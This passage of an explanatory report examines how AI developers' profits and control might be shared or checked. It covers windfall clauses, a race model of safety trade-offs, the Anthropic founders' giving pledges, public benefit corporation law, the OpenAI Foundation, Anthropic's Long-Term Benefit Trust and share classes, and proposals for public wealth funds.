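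They also consider basing the payment on the company's market value, which executives can't push down without upsetting shareholders. A developer might then owe money in a year when it made none, but it could pay in shares instead.

A takeover can put future profits beyond the clause's reach. If the developer sells its AI systems, the price counts towards its profit and the clause applies. But if its shareholders sell their shares to a larger company, the developer receives nothing, and the buyer can build the next system in a subsidiary that never signed. The contract should bind any buyer and every company in its group.

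The developer and the distributor could also agree to change the terms, as OpenAI and its investors did with the cap. A distributor that has waited 15 years without receiving anything may accept a small guaranteed payment and release the developer from the rest. A developer earning more than 1% of world output could also outspend almost any opponent in court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring the developer to pay the distributor's legal fees and to share any AI that would give the developer an advantage in the lawsuit.

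### Would a clause slow a race?

O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with who gets the money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack, examines whether the promise could also make development safer. It adds a windfall clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, in which developers give up safety for speed and "enmity" measures how much each minds losing to another. Under the clause, the winner donates a fixed fraction of its prize to good causes. The clause takes effect only if every developer has signed, so none risks being the only one bound.

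The result depends on how much the developers value the donations. The table applies the model's formulas to two bitter rivals, with an enmity of 1, who know each other's capabilities. The maximum capability is set at 1. Each developer values its own success at 1 if it keeps the whole prize, and a disaster at 0.

| Share of prize pledged | Value of the donations to each developer | Chance of disaster | Each developer's expected payoff |
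|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 67% | 0.17 |
| Half | None | 67% | 0.08 |
| Half | 60% of keeping the money | 49% | 0.28 |
| All | 60% of keeping the money | 0% | 0.60 |

If the developers like the causes, the loser gets something it values when the winner succeeds. Losing hurts less, so each has less reason to cut safety. Both gain from the lower risk of disaster, and in the last row they gain so much that they are better off giving everything away.

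A developer should sign the full pledge if the donations are worth more to it than its expected payoff from racing without a clause. For the two bitter rivals, that payoff is 0.17, so they need to value the donations only about a sixth as much as money they keep. With five bitter rivals, each expects just 0.03 from the race, so they need to value the donations only slightly. In a milder race between two developers, they would have to value the donations about 60% as much as money they keep. This explains why Bova and colleagues find that developers join more readily when competition is more dangerous, since they have less to lose by changing the game.

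Signing a pledge can still make sense after the developers learn who is ahead. For example, a leader with a narrow advantage might be able to take only enough care to succeed half the time. If it values donated money at 60% of money it keeps, pledging 62.5% would let it become completely safe and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. A leader far enough ahead to be safe already would gain nothing by signing. A leader that had signed a full pledge earlier would want to renegotiate a smaller one, though in most of the cases that Bova and colleagues examined, it would still prefer the full pledge to no pledge.

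The result would not hold if developers cared only about their own money. The second row of the table shows this case, in which the clause halves their payoff and makes nobody safer. A single refusal would also overturn the result by stopping the clause from taking effect, and the most reckless developer may be the most likely to refuse. Finally, the other developers must believe that the winner will pay, even though it may by then be the most powerful company in the world.

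A clause meant to slow a race would also have to be far more demanding than the one O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. Their brackets would take 8.5% of a $2 trillion profit. In the bitter rivals' race, a pledge of that size lowers the chance of disaster only from 67% to 65%, even if both rivals value the donations at 60%.

### If the winner controls the donations

In 2023 Larks, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the promise could have the opposite effect. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company normally has a claim on 10% of its profits. If a clause gives away half the profits and she chooses the causes, she has 5% for herself and control of another 50%. That may be worth much more to someone with political ambitions.

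The clause may also make losing worse for rival executives. They often own shares in many companies, so they get a little richer when a competitor does well. Under the clause, part of that money would go to causes chosen by someone whose politics they may detest.

Bova and colleagues' model can represent this objection by letting the winner and loser value the donations differently. Suppose each of two developers considers the other's success half as good as its own, so enmity is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 42%. The winner then gives away half its profit. If it picks the causes and values them as much as its own money, while the loser sees no value in them, winning is still worth 1 but the value of losing falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Enmity rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster to 56%. If that half goes instead to a shared fund that both value 60% as much as their own money, the chance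 of disaster falls to 28%.

Some forum users replied that O'Keefe and colleagues' distributors would be independent of the company. Larks answered that he knew of no company that had signed such a clause and set up a legally binding trust, and that executives would have a lot of influence over any such trust. Asked about board oversight, he said it might prevent the worst abuses, such as yachts for the chief executive, but would still let management choose among charities. Another reply was that a developer that expected to lose would still feel safer if the winner had signed something than if it had to rely on ordinary corporate governance.

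Larks's own remedy was for every developer to name the same recipients in advance. Equal cash payments to everyone would work, as would non-voting shares. The objection is strong against a promise to "benefit humanity" with the details left for later, but it mostly disappears if the contract names a recipient the winning developer can't influence.

He also noticed that counting profit before tax could make a developer lose money by earning more. If a government taxed very large AI profits at 60% and let the company deduct only a fraction of its donations, a developer in the 50% donation bracket could lose more than a dollar for each extra dollar it earned. An earlier paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), suggested relieving the developer if taxes and donations together became unreasonable.

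### Has anyone signed?

No leading AI developer has publicly adopted a windfall clause, although OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 report. The closest equivalent is the OpenAI nonprofit's right to extra shares if the share price rises far enough. This resembles a variant that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, in which a developer hands over shares when its profits or market value pass a threshold. But the recipient is OpenAI's own nonprofit, and the trigger isn't tied to world output. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has no trigger because the company has already put the shares in.

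Competition for investment probably explains much of the reluctance. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw that investors might prefer developers that had promised nothing, and OpenAI's trouble with its cap suggests they were right to worry. They proposed selling new investors shares with a claim on the windfall ahead of the distributor's. That would make raising money easier, but each sale would leave less for the public.

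### The Anthropic founders' pledges

Individuals can promise their own wealth without asking a board or other investors. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions and that the company would match their donations.

The value of the founders' pledge has risen with the share price. Fortune (2026) put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion when they made the pledge, so 80% of the seven founders' wealth came to roughly $21 billion. By October they together held stock worth about $99 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the December peak, 80% of their shares were worth about $164 billion, nearly as much as a developer earning $2 trillion would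 owe in a year under the windfall clause.

The pledges have very little legal force. The company's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients undecided (Faisal, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, 2026). To enforce one, a charity would have to show that a founder had promised it something, and none can. Even so, some nonprofits are already preparing to expand (ABC News, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

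The founders could easily make a firmer promise. Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, offers a binding agreement to donate part of the proceeds when a founder sells shares. A founder could also move shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity, as some Anthropic staff have already done. She could not take the money back, but she could advise on where it went. American law sets no deadline for such a fund to pass the money on, so years can pass before the donation helps anyone.

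Larks's concern also applies here, because the founders will choose the causes. Their rivals may not find it reassuring that seven people at Anthropic would direct $164 billion if the company won. Amodei himself writes that a problem this large will ultimately need government action, and he supports progressive taxation.

### What became of similar promises

The obvious comparison is the Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. More than 250 very rich people have signed its non-binding promise to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. According to Longterm Wiki's *Giving Pledge*, a page written largely by AI, only 36% of the signers who have died met their commitment. The figure appears to come from the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank critical of billionaire philanthropy.

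This is weak evidence. Few signers have died, estates can take years to settle, and living signers can still keep the promise in their wills. But their fortunes have often grown faster than they have given money away. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) also calls the follow-through underwhelming. It says this is partly because some founders are so overwhelmed by advice when they can first sell their shares that they go back to work and let the opportunity pass. Anthropic's founders are now at that stage.

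Google set a better precedent for a company's promise. When it filed to go public in 2004, it promised about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. But the promise was small, and Google had just told thousands of new shareholders about it. Neither the Giving Pledge nor the 36% figure shows what a founder would do under a binding contract.

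### Signs of an empty pledge

A pledge to share extreme profits should first name a recipient. If the money is promised to "humanity", nobody in particular can collect it or object when a payment is late, and if it is promised to a foundation that the company has yet to create, the company will choose the directors. The recipient should exist and have its own lawyers before extreme profits look likely.

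The pledge should also give a date or an event that makes payment due. "Over my lifetime" may mean 50 years. A windfall clause makes payment due when profits pass a threshold, but the threshold may be so high that the company never reaches it. An analyst can check this by calculating what the company would owe at twice, five times and ten times its current profit. If it would owe nothing at any of these levels, the promise is mostly publicity. If a company's profits stay just below 1% of world output year after year while its spending on computing power soars, that suggests it is avoiding the 20% rate.

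Finally, someone must be able to sue if the company misses a payment. A simple test is to ask the company who would bring the case, in which court, and who would pay the lawyers. The founders' pledges fail this test because nobody could bring a case to enforce them.

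## Placing shares and votes with a public-benefit body

A founder can go back on a pledge to give away her shares until she transfers them to a charity or trust that exists to serve the public. She can transfer votes as well as money. OpenAI and Anthropic have each placed part of their ownership or control with such a body. Both are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), a status that people often assume is a protection in itself.

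### What PBC law requires

Both companies are registered in Delaware, where a PBC's directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of the people the company affects and the company's stated public benefit. The law doesn't set how much weight each should get. A court will accept the directors' decision if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict.

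Directors can therefore make almost any decision they can explain. In the launch-or-wait example, waiting costs shareholders $15 billion and benefits the public by $205 billion, so a board that accepted those figures would struggle to defend launching. But a board that put the chance of failure at 1% would expect waiting to cost shareholders $19 billion and benefit the public by only $33 billion. A court would probably accept either choice from that board.

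Members of the public can't sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit, because the directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore greatly reduced the stake needed to sue. About 16,400 shares would have been enough at the December peak, whereas shareholders in OpenAI, which is unlisted, would need 2% of the company, worth about $25 billion at its latest reported valuation. Still, most people who hold $2 million of Anthropic stock bought it to make money, and a successful claimant would usually get a court order but no damages.

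The directors must also report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but they need not publish the report or hire an outside auditor. A company can give up PBC status by an ordinary majority vote of its shareholders, a threshold that Delaware lowered from two thirds in 2020.

### How much the status has mattered

Investors don't seem to mind the public benefit corporation (PBC) form. *The Future or Fancy?* (Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon, 2021) counted 295 PBCs that raised about $2.5 billion in venture capital between 2013 and 2019. The investors may have valued a social mission or expected the legal duty to cost them nothing.

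Jill Fisch and Davidoff Solomon's *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021) supports the second explanation. They read the charters of the most economically important PBCs and found most of the stated purposes too vague to enforce. Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) found that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations, formed under similar laws in other states, had produced the public reports those laws required. None of these studies compares a PBC's conduct with what the same company would have done without the status, so they can't rule out that the status influences directors who already want to do the right thing.

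Elon Musk's xAI shows that benefit corporation status may mean little when one person controls the company. xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in March 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk's lawyer still called xAI a public benefit corporation in court papers in May 2025. CNBC found the change in state records that August.

Anthropic and OpenAI could not give up their public-benefit corporation status so easily. In Delaware, the board has to propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it. A public-benefit body chooses most or all of the board at both companies, so that body matters more than the status itself.

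### Separating money from votes

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on money and a vote, but lawyers can split the two. When Yvon Chouinard's family gave away the clothing company Patagonia in 2022, a trust received all the voting shares, which made up 2% of the company. A nonprofit received the other 98%, which carries no votes, and spends the dividends on protecting the environment.

OpenAI gave one charity both a financial stake and votes, but a public-benefit body can also hold just one of these. A body with only a financial stake can fund good causes but can't stop the company from doing harm, and its income rises with the company's profits, like any other investor's. If it holds only votes, it loses no money by telling the company to slow down, but it needs someone to cover its expenses and tell it what the company is doing.

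### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation in the October 2025 restructuring. Its 26% stake in the company was then worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the shares at $140.2 billion and the warrant at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. The total makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

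The Foundation's 26% stake has shrunk since, because OpenAI keeps selling new shares. In early 2026 OpenAI raised about $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which gave the new investors about 14% of the company. If the Foundation received nothing to offset this dilution, its stake fell to about 22%. At the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 22% is worth about $275 billion, so the Foundation is much richer despite owning a smaller share.

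The Foundation keeps control even if its stake is diluted, because its special voting rights don't depend on the size of that stake. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove any of them. OpenAI confirmed this power in a memorandum with California's attorney general (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The memorandum also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model that has passed the company's own safety tests.

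Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced matching terms. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests. This duty is much stricter than the one PBC law imposes, and two state officials, as well as shareholders, have an interest in enforcing it. OpenAI must also notify Jennings before making significant changes to its governance.

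The terms are weaker on board independence. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in supervising the company they are largely supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement improved on earlier proposals, but that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Jennings's terms required at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. The chair, Zico Kolter, was already off it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. These two directors can raise concerns, but they can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

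The Foundation has barely begun spending. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to EconoTimes. That is 0.025% of its year-end wealth, though it had owned the shares for only two months. It has promised $25 billion for health and for what it calls AI resilience, but has set no deadline. American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets each year, which would be over $8 billion here. The rule doesn't apply to public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as one.

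### Would a charity slow the company it lives on?

OpenAI loses money and pays no dividends, so the Foundation can raise $25 billion only by selling shares or borrowing against them. If it only sold shares, it would have to sell about an eleventh of its stake at the November valuation, and more if the price fell. A charity about to sell shares has a strong reason to want a high price, and a safety scare is one of the things most likely to lower it.

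We can use the launch-or-wait example to work out how strong this reason is. The next table shows the grant money that different bodies would expect to lose if the developer waited, and the public's gain per dollar of lost grants. The last row adds an imaginary warrant that pays $20 billion if an early launch succeeds and nothing otherwise.

| What the body holds | Grant money lost by waiting ($bn) | Public gain per dollar lost |
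|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 0 | No loss |
| 5% of the shares | 0.75 | $273 |
| 22% of the shares | 3.3 | $62 |
| 22% and the warrant | 22.3 | $9 |

A foundation with 22% should still wait, unless it believes that each dollar it gives away does more than $62 of good. The warrant row overstates the danger from OpenAI's real warrant, since a one-year delay would seldom decide whether the share price reaches a target 15 years away. But a right that pays only after enormous growth still rewards its owner for taking risks.

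The answer changes if the company tells the Foundation's directors that the chance of failure is 1%. By that estimate, waiting costs the Foundation $4.2 billion and gains the public $33 billion, or about $8 for each dollar of lost grants. Philanthropists who fund vaccines or medical research often believe their grants do better than that. The directors could therefore approve the launch with a clear conscience while relying on a risk estimate from the people who want to launch. So the Foundation needs independent technical advice at least as much as it needs disinterested directors.

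Selling shares would help too. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company because too much of its wealth was in one stock. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, the town of Hershey protested, and the trust turned down a $12.5 billion offer. Selling its controlling stake would have ended the trust's control, but the OpenAI Foundation can sell shares without losing control because its right to appoint directors is separate from them. If it sold steadily until it held 5%, it would have money for grants and little to lose from a delay.

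### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

For generations, charitable foundations in Denmark have controlled large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The donor can't take the shares back, and a government agency supervises the foundations.

Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. An often-quoted figure from this line of research is that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. Foundation ownership doesn't seem to reduce profits. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that listed foundation-owned companies did at least as well as others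 on stock returns and accounting profits.

Part of the difference in survival must come from selection, because founders don't usually set up a foundation to own a struggling company, and a company that fails early never gets one. The comparison also doesn't directly measure harm to outsiders. It does suggest that a foundation can own a company for decades, with lower debt and slower change, without ruining it. That is some evidence against the claim that only profit-seeking owners can run a company well.

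In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen scored foundations on their "managerial distance" from their companies, meaning how far a foundation's board could judge the business from outside instead of helping to run it. Companies whose foundations kept more distance were more profitable. This is only a correlation, and it concerns profit rather than safety. But if distance helps a board judge even commercial performance, OpenAI's overlapping boards look like a mistake whatever the Foundation is for.

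The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but has about 77% of the votes, and in 2025 it used that power to change the company's board. The American company Eli Lilly had overtaken Novo Nordisk as the market leader in weight-loss drugs, and Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. The Foundation wanted to replace much of the board at once, while the board wanted a slower handover. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would step down. Shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, to replace Lund 24 days later.

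The Novo Nordisk Foundation had power over the company and used it because it thought the company had reacted too slowly to a competitor. The Foundation's grants depend on Novo Nordisk's success, and it behaved like a determined investor. It also reduced its distance from the company by putting the same man in charge of both boards. The Foundation may have restrained the company in less visible cases, since companies don't announce the risks they chose not to take. But in the clearest public example of a charity using its control over a leading company, the charity pushed the company to compete harder.

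### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic separated voting rights from financial rights. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
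| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The structure is now in force. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the first trade was at $111.50. Having almost no say therefore did not put buyers off, and they are used to it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites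 figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of share.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it picks four of the company's seven directors. In October the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance in general rather than AI safety in particular. The trustees choose their own successors, though Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law programme on AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

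Class T shares give trustees no financial stake, so they gain nothing from an early launch and lose nothing by delaying one. In that respect the Trust is better placed than the OpenAI Foundation, but it has less control over any particular decision. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They work through the directors they elect, who have to win a vote, find out what the staff are doing and persuade or replace the chief executive.

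The Trust has the power to appoint a majority of the board, but a single vacancy can leave it without one. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the right to break a tie.

The founders' Class F share gives them control over the election of the other three directors and nearly everything else that shareholders decide. New share issues can't dilute it. The founders vote it by majority, so any four of the seven who agree control 50.1% of the general vote. If they can't agree, it follows the Class A votes. Because the share carries no financial rights, the founders can give away the 80% of their stock that they have pledged without losing control. The share lapses once the group has had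 fewer than three founders for 90 days. Nasdaq also treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", so the company may skip some of the exchange's usual rules on independent directors.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes "failsafe" provisions that have always let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to increase as the Trust gained the right to appoint more directors. Anthropic justified the provisions by calling the Trust an experiment, and it is fair to worry that five people nobody can remove might turn out to be incompetent. But the failsafe also means the trustees know that the people they supervise might remove their powers.

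The charter that Anthropic used before the listing had a second safeguard. The Trust's special share could become an ordinary one only if the Trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed, loops found. But the trust agreement was unpublished, so outsiders could not tell whether it offered an easier route. An earlier post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported the charter's voting thresholds from State of Delaware records and concluded that they removed few of its author's doubts about whether the Trust had real power.

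Under the new structure, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz. The employees vote through their Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to give staff the deciding votes on some corporate matters. The founders can't change the arrangement alone, and outside investors can't change it if the founders and staff oppose the change.

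Whether that makes the Trust safe depends on what the staff want. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they understand the technical risks better than any trustee. But they also own a great deal of its stock, so their own savings would be at stake if they voted on a long and expensive pause ordered by the Trust. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and the directors backed down. A vote lets staff apply the same pressure without threatening to resign.

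The Trust should grow stronger as founders leave. Once the Class F share lapses, no single group will hold a majority of the general vote, and the Trust will still pick four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. The lapse could be decades away, and the most dangerous decisions about AI may come much sooner.

A body with votes but no money at stake also antagonizes the people who pay for its decisions. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would oversee the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. In response, seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, according to Fortune (2026). The law professor Jesse Fried called the structure "an ill-considered arrangement" because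 the board could do so much damage and was so hard to remove.

Unilever got around the board's decision in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections. In 2025 the company that took over Unilever's ice-cream brands introduced term limits that forced out the board's chair. The independent board had enough power to hurt the owners, as Fried complained, but not enough to keep them from undoing its decision. A body meant to slow down an AI developer needs to be able to block the sale or transfer of the technology, as well as its release. Anthropic's earlier charter required the company to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, which at least gave the trustees time to act.

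### The fund that Anthropic still owns

Conversely, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has a financial stake in the company but no votes. Its Class N shares made up 5% of the company before the listing and make up about 4.7% now that Anthropic has sold new shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions possible uses of the money like large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI.

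The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations, but a parent company can generally rewrite a subsidiary's rules or take back its assets unless another agreement prevents it. For now the shares are set aside, and the gift becomes final only when money or shares reach somebody else.

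The fund is supposed to grow with the company. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, but the fund's size depends heavily on how those rises are counted. If the value grows tenfold and each step is 50% above the last, the company passes five steps and the fund reaches 15%. If each step is instead half of the original baseline, the company passes 18 steps and the fund reaches 41%. Every addition is at the board's discretion, so the fund could also stay at 5% or less. A public body negotiating a similar promise should insist on a formula, a worked example and automatic transfers.

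Giving the fund its own board would be safer than connecting it with the Trust, though connecting them would be easy. If the trustees controlled the fund's spending, they could guard the money independently because they have no shares, and the company could not quietly take it back. But they would then stand to lose grants from a delay.

### How to read such a structure

Company announcements tend to describe the purpose of a public-benefit body at length and its powers briefly. Four questions get at the powers.

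| Question | Where to look | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The charter or trust agreement, and how long past vacancies lasted | Executives, or people who also sit on the company's board |
| Who is paid, and in what? | Members' own shareholdings, and the source of the body's budget | Members hold shares, or the body needs a high share price to do its work |
| Who can amend the terms? | Voting thresholds, and who holds those votes today | The people the body supervises can reach the threshold together |
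| Who can sue? | State law, and any agreement with a public official | Only the company and its shareholders |

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly in who can enforce the public-benefit body's duties. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court over the OpenAI Foundation because it is a charity. Anthropic's Trust is a "purpose trust", a legal form with a purpose but no named beneficiaries. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, only the company itself and long-standing groups of large shareholders could enforce it. They would be best placed to object if the trustees stopped doing their job, but they would also benefit from the trustees' inaction.

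Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model next week and the public-benefit body thinks it is too dangerous. Under OpenAI's documents, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough, but the safety committee can order a halt the same day. Under Anthropic's documents, the trustees would first have to persuade the directors they had elected, and then replace them if that failed. Meanwhile, the founders might ask the staff to help them overrule the Trust. The trustees might well need at least a week to win.

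On paper, OpenAI's overseers can halt a release faster than Anthropic's trustees can, but they are closer to the company and its money. Anthropic could match that speed by letting the Trust suspend a release for, say, 60 days while the board considered it. To make its overseers as independent as the trustees, OpenAI could fill most of the Foundation's board seats with people who hold no position at the company.

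## Giving the public shares in AI companies

Anthropic owns its Public Benefit Fund and could still take the shares back, while the OpenAI Foundation's own directors decide how to spend its money. Some politicians and developers would instead put shares into a public wealth fund. Voters can remove the government that runs it. But the same government helps decide which AI systems companies may release, so it would be regulating businesses it partly owned.

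### How a state comes to own shares

The cheapest way for taxpayers to get shares is as a gift from the company, which existing shareholders would pay for. If OpenAI issued enough new shares to give the government 5% of the company, every existing owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about 22%, would lose roughly $14 billion at the November valuation, more than a fifth of the gift's value.

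A tax paid in shares also falls on existing owners, but it applies to companies that would never give shares voluntarily. Sam Altman's 2021 plan would collect the shares gradually, taking 2.5% of each large company every year and reaching half after about 27 years, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants to take half at once.

States can also buy shares, and several have. Brandsit's *Government funds are investing more and more heavily in AI* reports that state funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi joined a $20 billion funding round at xAI, and that Qatar's fund and Singapore's GIC backed Anthropic. A state that pays the market price gets nothing for free, and it may gain or lose money. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, points out that the United States would have to borrow the money. Buying 5% of Anthropic at its December peak would have cost about $110 billion.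 Interest at 4% would be $4.4 billion a year, more than the company's positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. Taxpayers would profit only if the shares gained value faster than the debt grew.

Finally, a state can take shares in return for aid. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of support for the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9% stake in the company. It has since made or planned similar deals with other chip companies and nine quantum computing companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

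### Votes, spread and the right to sell

Even a tiny shareholding can give a government a lot of power over a company. In 2025, Nippon Steel gave the US government a "golden share" to win approval for buying U.S. Steel. The share has no claim on profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, including some plant closures. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at a plant in Illinois. The administration objected, backed by the powers of its golden share, and the company dropped the plan. A government with a similar veto over an AI developer could stop a dangerous launch, but it could also use the veto for political gain, such as by stopping the developer from closing an office in a swing state.

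A large holding of ordinary shares amounts to control even without a majority, because many small shareholders never vote. If a fund holds 50% and the holders of four fifths of the other shares vote against it, the fund wins by 50 to 40.

A state that owns part of one developer profits when it beats its rivals, which gives the state an incentive to favor it when awarding government contracts. Owning the same percentage of every developer removes this incentive. The state would still profit when AI companies as a group did well at the expense of writers or office workers. It would also have to acquire shares in each new developer, or it would have a reason to protect the existing ones from competition.

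Selling shares turns paper gains into money that a government can spend, and lets a fund spread its risk. But a large owner can't sell quickly without pushing down the price, and a government in a hurry may sell at a bad time. The US Treasury took about 61% of General Motors when it rescued the company in 2009, had sold everything by the end of 2013, and lost roughly $11 billion on the rescue. A ban on selling would preserve the public's shareholder votes but leave citizens dependent on a few volatile companies. A sensible compromise is to sell a fixed fraction of the remaining shares each year and put the proceeds in a global index fund. At 5% a year, the public fund would hold about 60% of its original AI shares after a decade.

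### OpenAI's fund and the 5% offer

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a public wealth fund to give every American a stake in growth from AI. The fund could invest in companies that use AI as well as those that build it, and its returns could go directly to citizens. OpenAI left governments and companies to work out where the money would come from.

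It emerged in July that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government 5% of the company, in talks that The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described as early. The stake would be worth about $62 billion at OpenAI's November valuation. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes. The shares could go into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that the government set up for American children. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join.

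The offer became public days after Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. Altman may well have been sincere, since he had been proposing public shareholdings for five years. But officials who accept a $62 billion gift from a company awaiting their approval can't easily show that the gift didn't influence their decision.

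OpenAI's April plan would spread the fund's investments across the economy, so the fund would do reasonably well whichever developer won. Its other plan would start the fund with OpenAI's own shares, so the fund would do well only if OpenAI did, at least until others contributed.

### The Sanders bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, is far more detailed. It would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, hardware for them, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the scale of the leading models of 2023. Chipmakers and data centre owners would therefore have to pay along with developers.

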